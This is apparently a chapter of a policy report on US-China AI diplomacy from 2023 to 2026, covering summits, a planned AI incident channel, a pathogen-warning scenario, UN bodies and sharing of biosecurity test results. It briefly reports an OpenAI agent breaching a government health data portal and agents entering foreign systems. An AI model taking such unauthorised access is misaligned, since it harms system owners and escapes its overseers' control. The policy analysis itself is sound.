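The American and Chinese governments have to talk to each other if an AI system in one country causes damage in the other, or if an unexplained outbreak starts near a military laboratory, whereas DNA suppliers can compare refused orders without involving their governments. In November 2023, May 2026 and September 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, but officials are known to have held only two sessions. These contacts have produced several statements about human control and an agreement to set up an incident channel, but no limit on what either country may build.

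### From California to Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed to restore military contacts that China had broken off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American technology restrictions. The delegations probably did not discuss AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

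In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this and the Chinese government confirmed it in its own summary, so it is better documented than most of what the two countries have agreed on AI since. The promise required little of either government, because neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine and neither offered a way to check compliance. Four months before the Lima meeting, China had suspended wider talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

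The AI talks then lapsed. A session planned for September 2026 would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It would be the second formal session, about 28 months after the first. Less than a year after the first session, OpenAI's o3 model matched a team of expert virologists on the troubleshooting test described earlier.

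### Two summits in 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, White House officials said a channel of communication with China was essential because of systems like Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* also reports that China had proposed a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister. One reason to expect little from the dialogue was that neither ministry specialises in AI.

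The two governments gave the result different prominence. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May was about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held those talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry was apparently counting only sessions under the two countries' trade consultations, which would exclude the Geneva talks.

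That setting helps because Bessent and He already meet regularly and both have access to their presidents, but it also ties the AI talks to tariffs. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the trade consultations broke down, the AI dialogue would lose its forum.

At the September session, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel at their summit that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

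Trump showed little interest in going further. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

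### Two versions of the same agreement

Governments usually publish separate accounts, or *readouts*, of a meeting. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts on the dialogue, which are similar but not identical.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
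| **Next session** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **The term "super intelligence"** | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording but writes "AI" |
| **Aims, September** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and also prevent misuse and keep AI under human control |
| **Military decisions, November** | Humans must take part, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

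The White House wrote that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump himself made only the weaker claim that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, in a post reported in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. A Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American choice and that all sides could seek consensus as the technology developed, but did not agree to the change.

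The disagreement over the word "superintelligence" is mostly symbolic, because the Trump administration uses it for all AI. It would matter if officials used the word to decide what the channel covers. Many researchers reserve it for AI far more capable than any human, which would exclude both a chatbot that helps someone make a toxin and a biological design tool. An agreed list of reportable incidents would make the disagreement harmless.

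The passages on AI quoted from the September and November readouts do not mention biological or chemical weapons. The nearest wording is China's September call to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", quoted by War on the Rocks (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons among the shared risks, but that description comes from the news agency AFP, not from either government. Officials could still interpret "misuse" to include weapons without another summit. Until they do, nobody can say that the two governments have agreed to cooperate against AI-assisted weapons.

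### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents, but warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

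The next day the two countries' foreign ministers spoke by telephone, and their governments again gave different accounts. The State Department said they had discussed peace and denuclearisation, while China's account did not mention denuclearisation.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump spoke of expanding cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, according to the Bulgarian article *Доналд Тръмп: Не подкрепям „независимостта на Тайван“* (24 Chasa). The leaders also agreed to write an action plan for the overall relationship. The White House had not yet issued its own readout when HeadTopics published *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

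A day later, Bessent made the most specific claim about AI, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this, so the claim rests on one American official's description of a private conversation.

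Bessent first said that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then that it ruled out launching a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first description would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Neither would do much about biological weapons, because a general who personally ordered an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be complying with both.

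Trump's remarks about regulation are also hard to reconcile. He said that he and Xi both wanted rules for AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that each country should write its own rules. That position would be consistent with both statements and with an incident channel, but not with a treaty.

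Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day. The three issued a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration also covered reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the three governments' published versions differed mainly in the order of names. They therefore agreed on this text much more closely than the United States and China agreed on anything about AI at their bilateral meeting.

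The declaration is very modest. The leaders set no date for the nuclear talks, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). None of its four points covers AI, biological weapons or chemical weapons, although Russia and Western governments were accusing one another over chemical attacks in Ukraine that month.

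### The November session and Miami

The dialogue session that the leaders had promised in September was separate from their conversation in Shenzhen. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary by Abiri (2026) for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the session as due that month. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had settled on 27 November. Whether they met remains unconfirmed. A meeting on that date would have fulfilled China's promise of a session "in November", and the American promise if "by November" meant by the end of the month.

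Trump says he will meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). He did not mention an AI agenda. The simplest useful result would be for the two governments to announce which office in each country will answer the incident channel and when the channel will start.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

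The break-in at Hugging Face came in July. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. War on the Rocks also reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly led to a clash between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran in the spring.

The diplomacy began before these incidents. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to talk, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Before that summit, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents.

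The incidents seem to have made the talks more practical. In May the leaders agreed only to a dialogue, and in September they added a channel for a particular purpose. Autonomous agents had shown that a company could attack a foreign computer system without anyone in its government knowing. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP, wrote that if such agents entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. If they reached a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

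This helps only partly with weapons risks. The two countries have now agreed on a purpose for a channel, and an accident in an automated biology laboratory would fit it reasonably well. But most of the examples experts discuss are cyber incidents. If officials write the definitions and choose the staff with hacking in mind, the channel may have nobody who can judge a report about a biological virus.

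### What an incident channel needs

A government cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. China already has a reporting duty for public AI services. Without a federal duty in the United States, American warnings through the channel would depend on California's reporting rules, voluntary company reports and what American agencies discover themselves.

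The two governments then need to agree how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes most failed attempts, and the other country would want to know about a failed attempt to make a weapon.

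Chinese expectations go further. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Washington would find the last item difficult, since it has not accepted federal penalties for its own companies. The list suggests that some people in Beijing want more than a symbolic hotline.

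The channel also needs someone to answer it. American trade negotiator Jamieson Greer noted in September that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI testing institutes. For weapons risks, those staff would need a biologist and a chemist on call, because a trade official cannot tell whether an experiment described to them is alarming.

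The hardest requirement may be protecting secrets. A report on how someone got past a model's safeguards also gives its readers the method, and a report about a stolen model may reveal how the owner stores its other models. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how both sides protect such information. A first message could leave out the method, as the short incident form suggested earlier for regulators does, and also state whether the danger is continuing.

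Notification also comes too late for an open-weight release. Abiri argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices has a similar focus and would let each country keep its own law.

### A user asks for help with a pathogen

Suppose an American developer's filters flag a user, apparently in Shanghai, who has spent ten days seeking help to grow a known pathogen. The model refused most of the requests, but the user has mentioned having access to a laboratory the following week. The developer bans the account and then has to get a warning to somebody in Shanghai who can act on it.

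It could stall at the company, which would generally have no legal duty to report an attempt that had caused no harm. The company might voluntarily inform the FBI, as Anthropic told government authorities about the scientists it banned, or decide that closing the account was enough.

American officials would then have to decide whether to pass the warning on to Beijing. They would have good reason to do so at once if they thought the user was acting alone, but they might prefer to keep watching if they thought the user worked for a Chinese state programme, because a warning would reveal what they can see. If an intermediary had passed on the requests, as in Anthropic's chikungunya case, they might not know which was true, or even whether the user was in China.

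The threshold could also stop the message. The case fails Chan's test because nobody has been hurt, and it doesn't meet Triolo's trigger because no agent has broken into anything. Sisson's category of deliberate attacks comes closest, but nobody has attacked yet. A channel built around the examples experts usually give would probably not carry this warning.

If it did, officials would have to decide whether to include the user's account details and internet address, which might let Chinese police find the user within hours. But the user could be a vaccine researcher with an ordinary reason to hide, or the police could use the details for some other purpose. Leaving the details out would be safer but might make the warning useless.

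In Beijing, the message might go first to trade officials, since He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China. They would have to pass it quickly to police or public health officials. If the laboratory belonged to the army, Chinese officials might treat the warning as an accusation, a form of the security dilemma.

The same case in reverse would start more easily, because a Chinese provider that caught a user in Ohio would have to report illegal activity to Chinese authorities. Beijing might therefore know within days, but no published rule would require it to tell Washington. If the user in either country had downloaded an open-weight model, no company would notice.

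Police cooperation may suit cases involving a lone suspect better than the incident channel. American and Chinese police already work together on drugs and online fraud, and Xi said in Shenzhen that this had produced good results. Trying to grow a pathogen at home is more like manufacturing drugs than launching a missile. The incident channel could carry a first warning that named only the type of danger and its urgency. Police could then share suspects' identities if the receiving country opened a criminal investigation and agreed to report the outcome.

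### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up several confidence-building measures while each had thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at the other. War on the Rocks uses these measures to judge what an AI channel might achieve.

| Measure | What it provided | Closest use for AI and weapons risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | A direct link between the two leaderships | Assurance that an outbreak or AI attack was not deliberate |
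| **Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972** | Rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, with regular reviews | Rules of conduct, such as keeping AI agents out of hospitals and nuclear systems |
| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed 1987** | Permanent offices that exchange notifications | Staffed desks for incidents and suspicious outbreaks |

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when messages between them took hours to arrive. It began as a teleprinter, partly because written messages are harder to misunderstand, and its operators tested it regularly. American presidents used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, though it did not settle those wars or reduce any country's arsenal.

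Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval officers reviewed dangerous encounters together. It helped that sailors on both sides had usually seen the same event. An AI agent has no national markings, so American and Chinese officials would often have to establish whose it was before they could discuss what it had done.

The risk reduction centres are probably the best model for the incident channel, because they have permanent staff and handle routine messages as well as emergencies. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their role to cyber incidents. But most of what the centres report, such as a planned missile launch, is under the reporting government's control. A private company will often be the first to know about an AI incident, and it may be unsure what happened.

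In November 2026, the US and Chinese armed forces held a crisis communication meeting in Washington and their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The maritime talks review agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These meetings continued despite new chip controls, so even a serious technology dispute does not automatically close every other channel of communication.

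### Whether communication helps without trust

Sceptics point out that neither the dialogue nor the channel limits anything. A developer in either country can build and release the same models as before, and neither government can inspect the other. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

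Sceptics also point to China's record of breaking off contact. It cut military contacts in 2022 and suspended nuclear talks in 2024, both times over Taiwan, and American officials complain that it has often left the existing military hotline unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If these channels close whenever relations get worse, they are least available when the two countries most need them. Russia did something similar in 2023, when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

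The usual reply is that rivals can learn from a message without believing all of it. An example shows when this is true. Suppose an alarming outbreak begins in one country, and its rival thinks there is a 10% chance that it came from a weapons programme. An innocent government would promptly explain the outbreak 80% of the time. A guilty one would give a false explanation 40% of the time and otherwise stay silent.

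The chance that the government is guilty falls from 10% to about 5% if it gives an explanation and rises to 25% if it doesn't. The rival learns something either way, even though it knows that a guilty government might lie.

If innocent governments also stay silent 60% of the time, because their officials are afraid to answer without permission, an unanswered call is not evidence of guilt or innocence, and the estimate stays at 10%. A message would not help either, since innocent and guilty governments would send one equally often. Unanswered calls are therefore the sceptics' strongest argument, because they undermine the channel even for a country with nothing to hide.

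The lack of limits and inspections is a weaker objection. It is a good reason not to call the channel arms control, but a warning about an accident can be useful without them. The channel does need both sides to reply routinely and to send messages that are hard to fake. Regular tests, with a named officer who may acknowledge a call without first asking a minister, would help make replies routine. In an outbreak, sharing an early genetic sequence and sending samples to a laboratory that both sides accept would let the rival check part of the explanation for itself.

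## Summits, United Nations bodies, testing institutes and scientists

The United States and China can run an incident channel by themselves, but a common test for AI models or a shared scientific view of how dangerous they are would achieve much less without the European Union and the many countries that use AI made elsewhere. Since 2023 governments have pursued common testing and a shared scientific view through four large summits, two United Nations bodies, a network of testing institutes and an organisation that China founded in Shanghai.

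| Forum | Position of the three powers | On weapons risks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley summit, 2023** | All three signed | Particular concern about biotechnology | Britain and the United States set up testing institutes |
| **Seoul summit, 2024** | The United States and the EU signed, China attended | Help with chemical and biological weapons named as a possible severe risk | Companies promised safety frameworks, and many published them |
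| **Paris summit, 2025** | China and the EU signed, the United States refused | Nothing specific | No known action on weapons |
| **New Delhi summit, 2026** | All three signed | Nothing specific | Voluntary projects, mostly on access to AI |
| **UN dialogue in Geneva, 2026** | China and the EU support it, the United States opposes UN governance of AI | General calls for safety | A second session in 2027 |
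| **China's organisation in Shanghai, 2026** | China only | Not among its three priorities | A Chinese offer of 5,000 training places |
| **Testing institutes' network, since 2024** | The United States and the EU, but not China | Three joint tests, all on other subjects | A guide to automated tests |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI summit, held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration saying they were especially concerned about AI risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific, writing that a model might pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

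The summits' most traceable result also came from Seoul, where sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. They agreed to define in these frameworks which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks.

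The Seoul promise therefore had some effect, mostly where a government later backed it with a law. Elsewhere, nobody checks compliance. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, which in CAISI's test answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Outsiders cannot judge whether such a release breaks the promise unless the company has said which risks it considers intolerable.

The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment, jobs and access. About 60 countries and organisations signed its statement, including China and the EU, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement did not deal properly with national security, so its refusal should not be counted as opposition to safety.

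In New Delhi a year later, nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States. That same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States could still sign because the declaration was voluntary. A text about sharing the benefits of AI is also easier to sign than one that says which models are too dangerous, and the number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the wording on weapons disappeared.

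### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A week before the first dialogue, the panel released a preliminary report warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

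The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). The UN's news service had described preventing "catastrophic harm" as part of the meeting's central question, in an article republished by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The results were much more general. Participants called for adaptive rules, wider access and respect for human rights, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

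The written submissions help to explain this. Governments were the only group to put *capacity-building* (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no AI industry and few computers has good reason to make that choice, but a forum that represents every country equally will then spend much of its time on access to AI.

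Both UN bodies are restricted to civilian AI. This would rule out discussion of a state's weapons programme, but not necessarily of the risk that a private person uses a public chatbot to grow a pathogen. The UN dialogue could therefore address that risk, on which the great powers' interests conflict least.

### Washington, Beijing and Brussels on the UN's role

The United States has objected to the UN's work on AI since the start of Trump's second term. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The administration also argues that central control would slow innovation and give authoritarian governments a say over a technology in which America leads.

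This argument is much stronger against a UN regulator, which nobody has created, than against a panel that can only write reports. A more careful version is that governments can distort a scientific process for their own ends, and that an advisory body may later ask for more power. The BWC talks in Geneva also show how long a UN-style consensus process can take. But the administration does use the UN when it suits its purposes, as when Trump announced his AI verification system for biological weapons at the General Assembly.

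China argues that AI governance is unfair because countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for making AI a global public good under the UN and respecting each country's sovereignty over its use of AI. Many developing countries find this argument persuasive on its merits.

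It also suits Beijing, which has many friends in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions put no duty on Chinese developers, and China can use the language of equal access to argue against American chip controls. The stress on sovereignty could become awkward if China's partners ever wanted to check one another's models, because a strong doctrine of sovereignty keeps out foreign inspectors.

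The European Union works with both the United States and China. It signed all four summit declarations, its members supported the UN panel, and it belongs to the testing institutes' network with the United States. No EU country has joined China's new organisation in Shanghai. The EU seems to want the UN for shared science and for giving poorer countries a voice, while it relies on its own law to bind companies. That gives European officials access to every important forum except China's, but little power to change what the other two do. They could still help by passing information between forums, for instance by bringing the institutes' testing methods to the UN panel.

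### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined. The 37 members include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa.

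WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. It will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), which is a little inconsistent with China's case for putting the UN at the centre. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) connects WAICO's founding with tighter American export controls on chips and model parameters, which Beijing describes as an attempt to keep technological hegemony.

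None of WAICO's three priorities concerns weapons, though its founding agreement mentions safe and beneficial AI. WAICO could raise or lower the risk. Its members will build open-source AI together, which may give more people access to capable models whose safeguards can be removed. But its training could also teach officials to test models and screen DNA orders in countries where few people can do either. China has offered 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. If even a few hundred of those places went to biosecurity, WAICO might do more for the countries with the weakest controls than all four summits have.

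SESEC leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones. How WAICO treats outside testing will be an early sign. A member that buys a Chinese model through WAICO could reasonably ask for a safety report first. If the council helped the member get one, it would be doing more than helping to sell Chinese models.

### Testing institutes without China

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testers in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both this network and WAICO. The American institute founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but the current name omits the word "Safety".

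China is absent partly because of the aims of CAISI, one of the network's leading members. CAISI takes part to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), so the network is unlikely to invite Beijing. Another argument for leaving China out is practical, since allies can exchange sensitive results more freely without it. But the network then lacks the country where many leading open-weight models are developed.

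The network has run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, covered general knowledge, invented answers and different languages. The second examined whether models follow safety rules across languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). None had biology or chemistry as a published subject.

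China's absence is only part of the explanation. The lists of participants in the second and third tests include every member except the United States, and UK AISI's account confirms this for the third. The American and British institutes did test biological capabilities together in late 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, but the two countries are very close allies with access to the same companies. The ten friendly governments have not yet publicly tried such testing as a group.

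In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first detailed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out the methods that reveal most about weapons risks, which are studies of uplift, attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents and assessments by experts. A tester who followed the guide could therefore still learn little about whether a model helps people make a weapon.

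The guide is still useful for comparing countries' models. It advises testers to grade all models' answers in the same way, but to adapt the instructions to each model when measuring the best it can do. Otherwise a Chinese model could look harmless because an American tester phrased the questions badly for it. The guide also refers testers to the European Code's requirements for valid and reproducible results. Since CAISI belongs to the network that wrote the guide, this is a small step towards the EU accepting American test results.

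The guide is public, so China can use it without being a member. Inviting China to technical meetings as an observer would be a modest next step, and CAISI could keep sensitive results for separate sessions.

### What testers can share

Testers have to publish enough for others to believe their results without giving attackers instructions. The network still listed this as an unsolved problem in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members have since tried to solve it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian institute, recommends openness by default but would keep chemical and biological test questions private.

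The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, set out three tiers for biology tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The table's middle column comes from that paper, and the last column applies the tiers to governments that do not trust each other.

| Information | Who should see it | Prospects between Washington and Beijing |
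|---|---|---|
| The question studied, general method, main results and limitations | The public | Both can publish this now |
| Detailed methods and full attack scenarios | Trusted agencies, researchers and developers | Poor, because neither counts the other as trusted |
| Private test questions and particular weaknesses of a model | The developer and a few authorities | A warning that leaves out the method |

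The two documents differ over who should receive sensitive findings. The Canadian institute would allow testers to send methods for getting past safeguards to members of the network over secure channels. The Frontier Model Forum would limit information about a particular model's weaknesses to people who need it to make a decision, at least until the developer has fixed the model or a set time has passed, such as twelve months. Neither delay helps much with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

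*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a similar sorting for the British and American institutes, with some information shared, some withheld and some decided case by case. Such sorting matters even among allies, because a set of dangerous questions shared among ten governments could leak from any of them.

Rivals could still compare results without exchanging questions. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese institute each wrote 100 private questions about why biology experiments fail, tested the same five open-weight models on them and published only the scores, the method and the margins of error. If both ranked the models in the same order, each would have a reason to take the other's test seriously. If they disagreed about one model, they could first check how each had run it.

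They would need enough questions for this to work, because otherwise two institutes could easily quarrel over a difference that was only chance. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87 might be no better. With 30 questions, the number CAISI reported for its cyber requests, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

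### Which research rivals could do together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that joint research in four areas would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
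|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols**, such as common incident definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification methods** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Tests of models** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Shared infrastructure**, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

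They conclude that protocols and verification methods are better suited to cooperation between rivals than tests and infrastructure are. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Tests are riskier because the techniques for getting a model's best performance can also improve the model, and because a good biology test contains specialist knowledge about weapons.

Events since April 2025 support both ends of the ranking. The clearest agreement between Washington and Beijing is the incident channel, which needs a common definition of an incident, one of the protocols Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices also falls under protocols. The two governments have announced no joint biology test or shared computing centre.

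Verification fits this pattern less well, because it ranks among the safer areas, yet no official American-Chinese research programme on it has appeared. One reason is that the ranking covers research into verification methods, which reveals far less than using them. Two laboratories can design a device that measures how much computing a data centre has used without either government having to let the other install it. The ranking also compares only risks, not benefits or political interest, and governments that see no treaty coming have little reason to fund ways of checking compliance with one.

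Testing software is a more encouraging exception to the ranking, because how a country shares a tool can matter as much as the area the tool belongs to. British and Singaporean institutes have published their software for anyone to use, so Chinese researchers can run the same programs without a joint project.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. A method for making an open-weight model's refusals harder to remove would be a good candidate for similar sharing today.

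### Scientists and companies outside official talks

Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call *track II*, have often been ahead of governments on weapons. At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, leading Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. No summit declaration has gone that far. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published similar red lines sixteen months later, though this does not prove that the scientists' statement led to them.

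The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is a list of research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling those systems after release. The list is useful for deciding what to fund, but it places no obligations on anyone.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, before the two governments began discussing the subject. Its participants have worked on common definitions of AI terms, which looks more valuable since the two governments began to disagree over "super intelligence". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, discuss the two countries' shared concern about biological risks from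 AI. Such talks keep people in contact when officials are not meeting. Their results are hard to measure because participants are more likely to influence a minister privately than through a published statement.

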